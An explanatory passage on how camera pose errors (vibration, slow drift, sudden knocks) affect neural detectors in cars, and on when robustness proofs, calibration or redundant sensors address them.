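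In principle, a proven guarantee is well suited to fast vibration. The camera's pose changes every frame, which leaves little time to measure it, but its angles should stay within a range that engineers can determine in advance. A proof covering that range would hold for every frame without any measurement. Current proofs are of little help because they ignore blur and rolling-shutter distortion and don't yet work for full-size driving detectors. For now, a stiffer mount and a shorter exposure are more practical, and frame-by-frame calibration is an option for cars with two cameras whose views overlap.

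Slow drift is well suited to measurement because the car has hours or weeks to measure it and can average over thousands of frames. Averaging leaves the constant offset, which the calibration program estimates. A guarantee for ±0.5° does not cover a camera that has drifted to 0.8°, and without measurement there is no way to know when the camera passes the limit.

There are also errors that no robustness guarantee can remove. When a camera points 0.5° too low, the tyres of a vehicle 50 m away appear in the image row where a correctly aimed camera would show those of a vehicle 71 m away. Software that knows only this row and the stored pitch must give the same distance in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. It needs more information, such as the horizon, the vehicle's size or a radar distance. Robustness proofs are therefore more promising for tasks whose correct answer doesn't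 depend on the camera's pose, such as recognising what a traffic sign means.

The two approaches can also be combined. If a monitor reliably detects every rotation above 0.5°, the proof only has to show that the network withstands rotations up to that limit. A sudden knock is the hardest case for this combination, because it may turn the camera several degrees at once, far beyond the proved range, and the car has to drive on wrong information until the monitor responds. The safest design for this case is a second sensor on a separate mount that can trigger the brakes by itself.
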